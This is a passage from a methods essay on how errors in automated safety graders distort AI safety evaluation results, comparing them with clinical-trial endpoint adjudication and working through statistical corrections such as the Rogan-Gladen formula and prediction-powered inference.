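Imperfect labels can also make a grader look better than it is. The perfect grader above agrees with the people on 94.5% of transcripts. A second grader might make 55 mistakes, as many as the people do, with 40 of them the same as theirs. It would disagree with the people on only 30 transcripts, 15 where only it is wrong and 15 where only they are, so its agreement would be 97%. Ranking the two graders by agreement would put the worse one first. Shared mistakes are a realistic concern, for example when a developer has tuned the grader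 on labels from the same reviewers.

Researchers often compare how often a grader agrees with people to how often those people agree with each other, and treat a match as a sign that the grader is about as good as it can be. In this example, two reviewers with independent errors would agree with each other on 89.7% of transcripts, about five percentage points less than each would agree with the perfect grader. A grader can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and one that only matches human agreement could still be making many mistakes of its own.

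### Better reference labels

An expert panel is the most direct remedy. If three reviewers with the error rates above label every transcript independently and the majority decides, the panel's sensitivity rises to 97.2% and its specificity to 99.3%. The perfect grader's apparent sensitivity rises from 67% to 94%. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.50, in the model that Kahan and colleagues used, it rises only to 70%. Reviewers who trained together on the same examples may be closer to 70%. Recruiting them from different organisations could reduce the correlation, but it also brings in different conventions, like the two committees' approaches to cancer deaths. The charter has to specify which convention the evaluation should use, because a majority vote cannot settle that.

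Repeat labelling takes less work if a second person reads only the transcripts that the first labelled as violations. In the example, the second person reads 135 transcripts instead of 2,000. If a violation counts only when both people agree, about 81 real violations and two false ones remain, and the perfect grader's apparent sensitivity rises to 97%. But the labellers now miss 19 real violations instead of 10, so the grader's apparent precision falls from 90% to 81%. An audit that needs both sensitivity and precision should also have someone reread a random sample of the transcripts labelled harmless.

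Having the same reviewer label a transcript twice mainly measures their consistency. If reviewers change their label on 4% of repeated transcripts, their average error rate is at least 2%, but it could be much higher if they repeat their mistakes.

Latent-class models treat the true label as unknown and use the pattern of agreement among several reviewers to estimate both the prevalence of violations and each reviewer's error rates. The standard version assumes that reviewers err independently of one another once the true label is fixed. It also assumes that each reviewer has one error rate for violations and one for harmless transcripts, regardless of how difficult each transcript is, and that reviewers do better than chance.

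Two reviewers are not enough to estimate the model's unknowns. The TECOS table has four cells, which provide only three independent numbers once the total is fixed, but the model has five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Many combinations would therefore fit the table perfectly, including one in which Duke was always right and another in which TIMI was. Three reviewers provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is enough to produce an answer but not to test the model's assumptions. Four reviewers provide 15 for nine unknowns, which allows some testing.

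Another option is to have two reviewers judge two groups of cases with different prevalence, such as the outputs of two models. This gives six numbers from which to estimate six unknowns, provided that each reviewer's error rates are the same in both groups. That is a strong assumption when comparing models, because a difference in error rates between models is one of the main things an audit is supposed to detect.

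When reviewers share errors, a latent-class model can produce wrong estimates with high confidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain violations. A careful person labels every transcript correctly, while two automated graders both catch the same 80 violations, miss the other 20 and raise no false alarms. The model can fit these labels perfectly by estimating that there are 80 violations, both graders are flawless and the person raised 20 false alarms. It can't distinguish the graders' shared errors from accurate agreement. More elaborate models allow for correlated errors, but they have more unknowns and need more reviewers or further assumptions.

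Cases with a known answer can help expose this mistake. An evaluator can plant violations in transcripts, as Ghafouri did when he altered agents' runs to skip a laboratory check, and mix them with ordinary ones. If both graders miss many planted violations and the person finds them, the model's conclusion is hard to believe. But the error rates on planted violations apply to the others only if both kinds are about equally hard to recognise, and a violation someone wrote for a test may be more obvious than one a model produced by itself.

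## When classification errors change the conclusion

Whether a grader's errors change the conclusion depends on how evenly they are spread across the models being compared, and on whether the evaluation reports a comparison or a single rate.

### Equal error rates shrink a difference

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's outputs are violations. The grader labels an output unsafe either because it catches a real violation or because it wrongly flags a harmless output. With a false-positive rate φ and a false-negative rate θ, the measured violation rate is

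*m* = *p*(1 − θ) + (1 − *p*)φ = φ + *p*(1 − φ − θ).

If the grader has the same error rates on two models, the first φ cancels when we subtract one model's measured rate from the other's:

*m*₁ − *m*₀ = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)(1 − φ − θ).

Kahan and colleagues use this factor for trials. If the two models are equally safe, equal error rates leave the expected difference at zero.

If the grader never flags a harmless output, the ratio of two models' measured violation rates is exactly right, however many violations the grader misses. False positives pull the ratio towards 1 because they add nearly the same amount to both rates. Suppose two models violate 1% and 2% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs. Their measured rates are 2.88% and 3.76%. The gap shrinks only from 1 percentage point to 0.88, but the second model appears to violate 31% more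 often than the first, when it actually violates twice as often.

Grading errors also make such a difference harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 transcripts per model with perfect labels and about 6,500 with this grader.

Shrinkage is more dangerous when a developer wants to show that a new model is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs and misses 40% of violations shrinks a true difference in violation rates to 58% of its size. A real increase of 1.5 percentage points would appear as 0.87 points, within a one-point margin.

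### Unequal error rates create a difference

Now suppose that two models both violate 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the violations from each. However, it wrongly flags 2% of model A's harmless outputs and 6% of model B's, perhaps because model B describes dangers in detail in order to warn against them. The measured rates are

A: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

B: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 10.2%

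Model B looks about 60% worse, although the models are equally safe. Grading more transcripts would only make the false difference more convincing. With 2,000 transcripts from each model, the difference would already be more than four times its standard error and would be highly significant in an ordinary statistical test.

For two equally safe models, the size of the false difference is

(1 − *p*)(φ_B − φ_A) − *p*(θ_B − θ_A).

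When violations are rare, a gap in false-positive rates therefore carries over almost fully into the measured difference between models, while a gap in false-negative rates has little effect. The 4-point gap above creates a difference of 3.8 points. If the grader instead missed 4 points more of one model's violations, the difference would be 0.2 points.

### The evidence that committees seldom change a result

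Endpoint committees exist largely to prevent such distortions, but in most trials where researchers have checked, the result was the same whether they used the committee's labels or the sites' labels. This is a serious objection to copying committees for AI evaluations.

Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* pooled 47 randomised trials with 275,078 patients, in which site assessors and a committee both judged the same subjective yes-or-no outcome. For each trial, the reviewers calculated a ratio of odds ratios by dividing the odds ratio based on the sites' assessments by the one based on the committee's. A value below 1 means the sites' assessments favoured the experimental treatment more than the committee's did. The pooled ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

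| Site assessors | Who identified the committee's cases | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded to treatment | Any method | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Not blinded | Someone independent of the site assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Not blinded | The site assessors | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

The differences between these groups were larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). The 0.76 would be expected if unblinded doctors favoured the new treatment and a committee that received cases independently corrected them, but it comes from only two trials. The ten trials in the last row are only weakly reassuring, because their committees could not restore events that unblinded doctors had left out. The reviewers, whose search ended in August 2015, conclude that committees may matter most when site assessors know the treatment and the risk of misclassification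 is high.

The results of a double-blind trial can be stable because adjudication removes a similar share of events from each arm, as it did in POINT. Farrant and colleagues report that the committee reduced the number of patients with the main endpoint from 129 to 121 on clopidogrel and from 170 to 160 on placebo, about 6% in each arm. The hazard ratio went from 0.76 to 0.75. For major haemorrhage, sites and committee agreed on only 77.5% of events, and the hazard ratio fell from 2.58 to 2.32 after a net change of one patient in the placebo arm, from nine to ten. When an endpoint is this rare, a single label can visibly change the estimate, though both hazard ratios show more bleeding on clopidogrel.

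The ADVANCE diabetes trial is a harder test because it made two comparisons in the same patients. The comparison of blood-pressure treatments was double-blind, but site doctors knew who was receiving intensive treatment in the comparison of blood-sugar targets. According to *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process*, sites reported a primary outcome in 2,443 patients, and the committee confirmed it in 85% of them.

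| Comparison | Risk reduction, sites' labels | Risk reduction, committee's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure (double-blind) | 8% (−1% to 15%) | 9% (0% to 17%) |
| Blood sugar (open-label) | 8% (1% to 15%) | 10% (2% to 18%) |

Neither estimate changed much, even where the doctors knew which treatment a patient received. But the outcomes were fairly objective and the trial had chosen leading hospitals, so this is weaker evidence about vague endpoints or inexperienced sites.

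Other reviews mostly agree. In a 2009 meta-analysis of cardiovascular trials, Pogue, Walter and Yusuf found that adjudication had no effect on study conclusions, although few of the trials were unblinded. Godolphin and colleagues found that omitting adjudication would not have changed the result of any stroke trial in their review, even where blinding was inadequate. Eikelboom and Yusuf (2023) go further in the title of their editorial, *Event Adjudication Is Unnecessary in Blinded Trials and May Be Detrimental*.

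Conclusions are less secure for outcomes that depend more on opinion than on test results. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* reports that adjudication left the main safety findings of ENOS, a stroke trial, unchanged. But it also cites a study in which adjudication changed the statistical significance of specific diagnoses of this kind, such as new heart failure.

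### What committees reject in heart-failure trials

*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (2024) goes further than most of this research by examining what happened to patients after the committee ruled. It covers seven double-blind trials with 46,691 patients. For each trial, the researchers compared the risk of death after a hospitalisation the committee confirmed with the risk after one it rejected. The last two columns give hazard ratios relative to patients with no reported heart-failure hospitalisation, adjusted for age, kidney function and other characteristics.

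| Trial | Cardiovascular deaths confirmed | Heart-failure hospitalisations confirmed | Risk of death after a confirmed one | Risk of death after a rejected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIGM-HF | 96.6% | 68.0% | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| ATMOSPHERE | 96.8% | 62.2% | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| PARAGON-HF | 90.7% | 69.2% | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| ASTRONAUT | 99.2% | 80.0% | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| RELAX-AHF-2 | 92.8% | 88.0% | 4.8 | 4.4 |
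| ALTITUDE | 90.9% | 61.6% | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| NAVIGATOR | 87.9% | 72.9% | 6.0 | 10.7 |

In five of the trials, the two risks were close. They differed in ASTRONAUT and NAVIGATOR, but in opposite directions, and each of these trials had only about 20 deaths after a rejected hospitalisation. Overall, a committee's rejection did not indicate that the patient had been less ill.

One explanation is that many rejected events were real heart failure. In PARAGON-HF, nearly 92% of rejections were due to missing documents, such as a record of the physical signs the definition required. The other explanation is that any hospital stay is a bad sign in such patients. *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Centrally Adjudicated Heart Failure Outcomes* (Carson, Teerlink and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for this from another trial, EMPEROR-Reduced. The death rate in that trial was highest among patients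 whose admission the site had attributed to heart failure but the committee had attributed to a different main cause. Later mortality therefore cannot prove that the sites were right, but it does show that rejected events were often medically important.

The seven-trial analysis also compared treatment effects calculated from the sites' labels with those calculated from the committees' labels. The sites' hazard ratios explained about 80% of the variation across trials in the committees' hazard ratios for cardiovascular death, 79% for death and hospitalisation combined, and 57% (interval 10% to 83%) for heart-failure hospitalisation alone.

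Rejecting events also reduced precision. For heart-failure hospitalisations, the variance of the estimated effect was typically 24% smaller with the sites' labels than with the committees', roughly the reduction a trial would get from 31% more events. For cardiovascular death, the committees' labels were about 11% more precise.

In theory, a committee should make a result clearer by removing false events that the drug could not have prevented. Seltzer and colleagues cite BEST, a beta-blocker trial in which the committee counted 21% fewer heart-failure events in the treatment group without widening the confidence interval. Whether removing events helps depends on how many of them were false. The seven trials suggest that heart-failure committees with strict definitions often remove real events too.

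In EMPEROR-Reduced, the committee's review lengthened the trial without changing its result. The number of patients counted as having a primary event fell from 534 in the sites' reports to 462 after review on placebo, and from 417 to 361 on the drug. That was a 13% drop in both arms, and the hazard ratio was 0.75 either way. If the trial had used the sites' reports, it would have reached its planned number of events three months sooner.

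Adjudication is also expensive. The ADVANCE researchers thought theirs had probably cost more than a million dollars, mostly for collecting and translating documents, paying adjudicators and coordinating the work. The seven-trial analysis cites an estimate from nine stroke trials that adjudication cost an average of more than £2,000 for each event label it corrected.

Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employed several of the analysis's authors. The analysis recommends deciding trial by trial whether to adjudicate, and acknowledges that a committee may be more important when a trial is unblinded or the endpoint is easy to misclassify.

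### Trials in which the count mattered

PARAGON-HF, one of the seven, is an exception to the general pattern. It compared the heart drug sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in 4,822 patients whose hearts still pumped fairly well. The rate ratio for cardiovascular deaths and heart-failure hospitalisations was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01, p = 0.06) by the committee's count, so the trial narrowly missed statistical significance. The ratio was 0.84 (0.74 to 0.97, p = 0.01) by the sites' count. MDedge reports that using the sites' labels added a net 170 events in the sacubitril/valsartan group and 232 in the valsartan group.

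In a briefing document for outside advisers, FDA reviewers (2020) called the value of adjudication "questionable in a blinded study with appropriate investigator expertise". They regarded the two ratios as virtually identical and attributed the lower p-value to the extra events, which narrowed the confidence interval. Judging from the published figures, the small shift in the ratio seems to have mattered at least as much. If the ratio had stayed at 0.87, the narrower interval would have given a p-value of about 0.04.

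The reviewers also objected to classifying every case as a yes or a no, and suggested giving events "partial credit" according to the strength of the evidence. When experts re-reviewed the trial's hospitalisations and assigned probabilities instead, the result was again nominally significant. All of these analyses came after the trial had missed its target, when everyone knew which count would help the drug. The manufacturer, Novartis (2020), announced that the advisers had voted 12 to 1 that the data supported using the drug in these patients.

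CHARM-Preserved had tested another drug, candesartan, against placebo in 3,023 similar patients. The main result, for cardiovascular death or heart-failure hospitalisation, was not significant. The American College of Cardiology's *Candesartan in Heart Failure—Preserved* (2014) gives two p-values for hospitalisations: 0.072 in the main analysis and 0.017 for the hospitalisations that sites reported. The abstract of *Effects of candesartan in patients with chronic heart failure* (2003) reports that 230 patients on candesartan and 279 on placebo were hospitalised, with the same p-value of 0.017, so these are evidently the sites' counts.

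Seltzer and colleagues side with the committee because a later trial, I-PRESERVE, found no benefit from a drug of the same class. That is indirect evidence at best, since I-PRESERVE tested a different drug and could not establish which of CHARM-Preserved's hospitalisations were due to heart failure. The FDA's reviewers saw much the same pattern in PARAGON-HF but were more inclined to trust the sites. In both CHARM-Preserved and PARAGON-HF, the benefit was small and the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, so a modest change in the number of events counted can change whether the result is significant.

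A committee can also make a non-significant result significant. The PLATO trial compared the clot-preventing drugs ticagrelor and clopidogrel in 18,624 patients. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025) reports a hazard ratio of 0.92 by the sites' reports (p = 0.095) and 0.84 after adjudication (p < 0.001). *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024) confirmed from FDA records that adjudication raised the number of patients counted as having heart attacks on clopidogrel from 548 to 593, while the number on ticagrelor stayed at 504.

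Critics and the trial's leaders disagree about what this means. Serebruany has campaigned against the trial for years and sued the manufacturer, and one of his co-authors is Marciniak, the former FDA reviewer who challenged RECORD. They suspect bias but concede they have no proof that the adjudicators knew which treatment each patient received. The trial's leaders reject the criticism, and the US Department of Justice closed an investigation in 2014 and later said the allegations lacked sufficient merit. A fair search for missed heart attacks could also have found more of them on clopidogrel if ticagrelor really was the better drug, so the totals alone can't show whether the adjudication was biased.

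### Whether graders have the same protection

Most of these trials compared randomised groups whose doctors did not know which treatment each patient received. Randomisation gave each group a similar mix of patients and hospitals, and a pill seldom changes how a heart attack appears in the medical record. Many of the sites' mistakes could therefore occur at about the same rate in both arms.

In an AI evaluation, the models being compared write much of what the grader reads. If one model refuses in a single sentence and another refuses at length with background information, the second refusal may be much harder for the grader to label, even when the models' names are hidden. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one grader's accuracy differed by 13 points between two models' responses to the same kind of plain request.

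The objection to adjudication is strongest when the outputs being compared are very similar, such as answers to the same prompts from two versions of a model that differ only by a little extra training. The grader's error rates are then likely to be similar for both versions, and having a panel relabel everything may waste money. The objection is much weaker when the models come from different developers or when a safeguard changes the form of the answers. The nearest clinical equivalent to these cases is an unblinded trial with a subjective endpoint, and Cochrane's evidence on unblinded trials is limited.

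### Absolute rates

Safety evaluations often report a single model's violation rate, which a developer or regulator may compare with a threshold. No subtraction then removes the false positives. If a model's true violation rate is 1%, and the grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, the measured rate is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%.

The same grader gives these results at other true rates:

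| True violation rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 5% |

With this grader, even a perfectly safe model would score 2% on average, so no model could be expected to score below a 2% threshold. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below φ/(φ + θ), here 16.7%, and too low when it is above. A lenient grader can pass a model that should fail. If it never flags a harmless output but misses 60% of violations, a model that violates 4% of the time scores 1.6% and passes.

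The clinical evidence gives little reassurance about event rates, because a committee can substantially change the number of events while leaving the hazard ratio unchanged. In ADVANCE, 21.9% of patients had a primary outcome according to the sites, compared with 19.1% according to the committee. In EMPEROR-Reduced, the figures were 25.5% and 22.1%. Neither change affected the comparison of treatments, but both noticeably changed the estimate of how often these outcomes occurred.

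Checking labels should also cost much less than in a trial, since nobody has to request or translate hospital records. Suppose a reviewer is paid £60 an hour and spends three minutes on each transcript, which comes to £3 per transcript. The grader above mislabels about 2.1% of transcripts when the true violation rate is 1%, so having one accurate reviewer read every transcript would cost about £144 per corrected label. Reading only the flagged transcripts would cost about £4.40 per correction, because more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, but the violations the grader missed would remain uncounted.

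### When a ranking survives

Some decisions depend only on how the models rank. If the grader has the same false positive and false negative rates on every model, and the two rates add up to less than 100%, the expected scores rank the models correctly, even if the scores themselves are badly wrong. Chance can still reverse the order of models whose true rates are close, especially when the grader is so inaccurate that all the scores are close together.

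If a grader's error rates differ between two models, it can rank them wrongly unless the true difference in their violation rates is large enough to outweigh the difference caused by the errors. In the earlier example, the grader wrongly flagged 6% of model B's harmless outputs and 2% of model A's. B had a true violation rate of 5% but scored 10.2%. A would have to violate more than 9.3% of the time to score worse than B, so if its true rate is between 5% and 9.3%, it gets the better score despite being less safe.

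Evaluators can estimate how large a gap between two models grader errors alone might create. Suppose they believe the grader's false-positive rates on the two models differ by no more than 2 points and its false-negative rates by no more than 10 points. If about 4% of each model's outputs are violations, the largest false gap is 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 10, or about 2.3 points. Errors of that size could produce a 1.5-point lead on their own, but not an eight-point lead.

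Evaluators need an audit sample from each model to justify those limits, and they can use the same samples to correct the reported rates. Pooling the samples would hide the difference in the grader's false-positive rate between models. If the two models in the example supplied equal numbers of harmless outputs, the pooled rate would be 4%, the same as if the grader wrongly flagged 4% of each model's harmless outputs.

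## Correcting a reported rate with an audit sample

Once an audit has measured a grader's error rates, evaluators can use them to correct the violation rate the grader reported and estimate the rate people would have found. The classic method is a formula Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

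The measured rate *m* depends on the true violation rate *p* and on the grader's sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*). Solving the earlier equation for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*m* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 6.4% of a model's outputs. The corrected rate is (0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.044 / 0.88, or 5%.

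The numerator subtracts the 2% that the grader would flag even if the model were perfectly safe. The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmless outputs as often as violations. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the numerator, especially when the grader is weak.

The result can also be negative. If the same grader had flagged only 1.5% of outputs, the formula would give −0.6%. Evaluators normally report this as zero, but it means that the grader cannot distinguish the model's violation rate from zero.

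### How a small audit limits the correction

Suppose the 98% specificity comes from a sample in which the grader wrongly flagged four of 200 harmless transcripts. The 95% confidence interval for specificity then runs from about 95% to 99.5%, and the formula gives corrected rates of about 1.6% and 6.6% at those limits. With 40 errors in 2,000 harmless transcripts, the range would be 4.2% to 5.6%. If sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only to 5.6%, because violations are rare.

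A proper interval has to allow for uncertainty in the measured rate and in both error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this variance:

Var(*p*) ≈ [*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*n*₀ + *p*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of outputs the grader labelled, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of harmless outputs and violations in the audit. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, the method first adds one success and one failure to each of the audit's two counts, and about two of each to the grader's count. It also shifts the interval's centre slightly.

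Suppose the grader flagged 640 of 10,000 outputs and, in the audit, misjudged four of 200 harmless outputs and five of 50 violations. The interval runs from 2.1% to 7.1%. More than 90% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity and only about 5% from the 10,000 graded outputs, so grading more outputs without enlarging the audit would hardly narrow the interval.

In simulations with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 audit labels, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values where the grader's two kinds of error canceled out.

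They also suggest how to divide the human labels. After a pilot with about ten cases of each kind, the audit should contain roughly

(1/*m* − 1) × √[(1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*)]

harmless outputs for each violation, or about 6.5 in this example. However, nobody knows which outputs are violations until people have read them. At a 5% violation rate, reviewers would have to read about 660 random outputs to find 33 violations. A plain random sample, with 19 harmless outputs for each violation, avoids this problem, and for the same number of labels its contribution to the variance is only about 5% higher.

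### Weighting by the grader's verdict

Evaluators who sampled flagged and unflagged outputs separately can correct the reported rate without calculating the grader's sensitivity or specificity. For each group, they estimate the share of outputs that people consider violations and multiply it by the group's share of all outputs. The sum of the two results is the corrected rate.

Suppose people read 90 of the flagged outputs and confirm 63 (70%), then read 210 unflagged ones and find one violation (about 0.5%). The estimate is

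0.064 × 0.70 + 0.936 × 0.0048 = 4.5% + 0.4% = 4.9%.

The correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which multiplies the reported rate by the grader's precision, is the first half of this sum.

The one violation among the unflagged outputs has a large effect on the estimate, which would be 4.5% without it and 5.4% with a second one. If people find none, the usual variance formula treats the violation rate among unflagged outputs as exactly zero. The true rate could still be about 1.4%, which would add 1.3 points to the total.

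The precision of the estimate depends on how the labels are divided between groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by grouping its answers according to the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, sampling each group equally gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while sampling in proportion to group size gave 2.46. The stated confidence was often wrong, but this did not bias the estimate because each group's weight depends only on its size.

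When violations are rare, the best way to divide audit labels between flagged and unflagged outputs is usually between an equal and a proportional split. In the running example, proportional sampling would assign only 19 of 300 labels to flagged outputs. The best split is about 90 flagged and 210 unflagged, because people disagree with the grader much more often about flagged outputs.

Developers already use this design outside safety testing. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes an audit for a search and recommendation system. The audit sample came from 48,876 graded records, of which the grader had labelled only 2,212 irrelevant. The audit oversampled the rarer labels and weighted the results to estimate rates for the whole set.

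### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with the grader's rate over all outputs and adds the average difference between the human and grader labels in a random audit. Suppose people read 300 of the 10,000 outputs at random:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 14 | 8 |
| Grader: safe | 1 | 277 |

Among the 300 audited outputs, people found 15 violations and the grader flagged 22. The average difference is −7/300, or −2.3 points, so the corrected rate is the reported 6.4% minus 2.3 points, or 4.1%. This method does not divide by *J*, so a weak grader worsens the estimate less than it does in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

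A tuned version adjusts how much weight the grader receives:

*p* = *h* + λ(*m* − *g*),

where *h* is the share of the audit that people labelled as violations and *g* is the share the grader flagged. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. In this audit, the grader flagged 7.3% of the sample but only 6.4% of all outputs, so the sample probably contained slightly more violations than usual. The tuned method therefore lowers the people's rate of 5%.

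With yes-or-no labels and many graded outputs, the best λ is approximately the confirmed share of flagged outputs minus the confirmed share of unflagged outputs, here 14/22 − 1/278 = 0.63. The corrected rate is 5.0% + 0.63 × (6.4% − 7.3%) = 4.4%. Weighting by verdict also gives 4.4%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with yes-or-no labels the two methods are equivalent in large samples, and that no other standard method is more precise when the audit is random.

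The table compares the methods on this audit. The last two columns assume the true values from the running example: a 5% violation rate, 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| Method | Estimate from this audit | Typical standard error | Labels needed for a 1-point standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | 1.3 points | 475 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0% | 1.0 | about 320 |
| Prediction-powered, ordinary | 4.1% | 0.9 | about 250 |
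| Prediction-powered, tuned, or weighting by verdict | 4.4% | 0.8 | about 190 |

Reading 90 flagged and 210 unflagged outputs, instead of 300 chosen at random, would reduce the standard error of the weighted estimate to about 0.6 points.

### What the comparison of methods found

Chen and colleagues found the same ranking of methods by precision, but with much larger differences when the grader was weak. In simulations where the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned method.

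They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They took three pairs of models, each with 414 to 494 human choices, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 make the same choices. They treated a random 10% of the human choices as the audit and estimated how often people preferred the first model. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

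| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 27 to 30 points |
| Prediction-powered, ordinary | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

An interval 76 points wide gives almost no information about which model people prefer. Even the tuned method probably gained little from the graders. An ordinary 90% interval calculated from 41 to 49 human choices alone would be about 25 points wide. The graders did little better than chance on some pairs, so their labels added little information.

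Rogan-Gladen is more reliable when violations are more common in the audit than in the evaluation, or less common, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason. Suppose evaluators audit the grader on a test set in which 20% of outputs are violations, then apply the results to the model that scored 6.4%. With a very large audit, the methods would give:

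| Method | Corrected rate (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.0% |
| Prediction-powered, ordinary | 6.8% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned, or weighting by verdict | 8.2% |

Weighting by verdict fails here because a flag is more likely to be correct when violations are common. People would confirm 92% of flags in the test set but only 70% in the evaluation. In a lay summary for *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues accordingly describe prediction-powered methods as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of human labels. When evaluators can audit a random sample of the outputs they are reporting on, the tuned method or weighting by verdict is the better choice.

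### How many outputs people should read

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, plans the audit in two stages. The grader labels all *N* outputs, and people label a random subset. The evaluators first calculate *n*\*, the number of human labels they would need without a grader. They then estimate *R*², the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones, from a pilot. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of outputs people must read:

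*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²).

In Kim's example, an evaluation that would need 200 human labels without a grader needs 65 if the grader labels 2,000 outputs and *R*² is 0.7. The number of human labels cannot fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here, however many outputs the grader labels.

If the pilot overestimates *R*², people will label too few outputs. With a true *R*² of 0.4, those 65 labels would be only as precise as 106 human labels without a grader, instead of the planned 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low *R*². The formula also allows for different sampling rates where the grader is more or less reliable, but this often reduces the number of human labels only modestly. When *R*² was 0.6 for one group of outputs and 0.3 for another, the reduction was barely 2%.

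A grader can save a smaller share of the human labels when violations are rare. In the running example, *R*² is 0.61, so the grader can save up to 61% of the labels. If the true violation rate were 1% instead of 5%, the same grader would have an *R*² of 0.27, because most of its flags would be false.

With the Rogan-Gladen correction, using a grader can require more human labels than doing without one. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. They calculated how many human labels an audit of each grader would need to match the precision of having people check a random sample of answers. Only six of the 56 pairings of grader and graded model needed fewer labels. The best was GPT-5.5 grading Llama-3.1-8B, where checking answers directly would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 graded about 84% of GPT-5.5's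 answers correctly, but auditing it would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a grader could be right most of the time while still accepting many of the wrong ones. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, none of the 56 pairings saved any labels.

These figures don't include the work of finding enough wrong answers for the audit. They are also of little use for judging the tuned method. That method can give a weak grader almost no weight, so in large samples it is never less precise than human labels alone. It can lose this advantage in a small audit, where the estimate of λ is uncertain.

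### The UK institute's regression model

A correction adjusts the total without explaining why the grader and the people disagree. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, the AISI study mentioned earlier, use regression to separate several possible reasons. For a yes-or-no safety label, a version of their model would be

log-odds of "unsafe" = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect.

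The grader effect shows whether a grader is generally stricter or more lenient than people. The model effect shows whether graders as a whole label one model's outputs unsafe more often than another's. The grader-by-model effect shows whether a grader treats one model differently from the rest, for example by favouring outputs from its own developer. Evaluators can add terms for response length or for individual prompts. With several graders and several people, the regression can estimate the average difference between the two groups. For anyone who labelled only a few outputs, it relies partly on their group's average.

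The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. It can also show whether low agreement comes from random inconsistency or from a constant difference in strictness. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, the usual measure of agreement was below zero, which suggested that the graders were almost useless. Agreement rose substantially after they removed each grader's average strictness from the predicted scores. A new threshold or a clearer rubric might fix a difference in strictness, but neither would do much for a grader that labels at random. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how common these problems are in real evaluations.

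An apparent grader-by-model effect in safety labels is a reason to compare the grader's error rates in each model's audit, but it doesn't prove that the grader is biased. In the earlier example, models A and B are equally safe, with people finding violations in 5% of each model's outputs, but the grader flags 6.4% of A's and 10.2% of B's. Compared with the human labels, the grader raises the odds of an unsafe label by 30% for A and more than doubles them for B, and the regression would correctly show that it treats the two models differently. But the regression can also show a difference when the error rates are identical. If one model violates 1% of the time and another 5%, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity on both nearly triples the odds for the safer model and raises them by only 30% for the other.

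### When the corrected rate is still wrong

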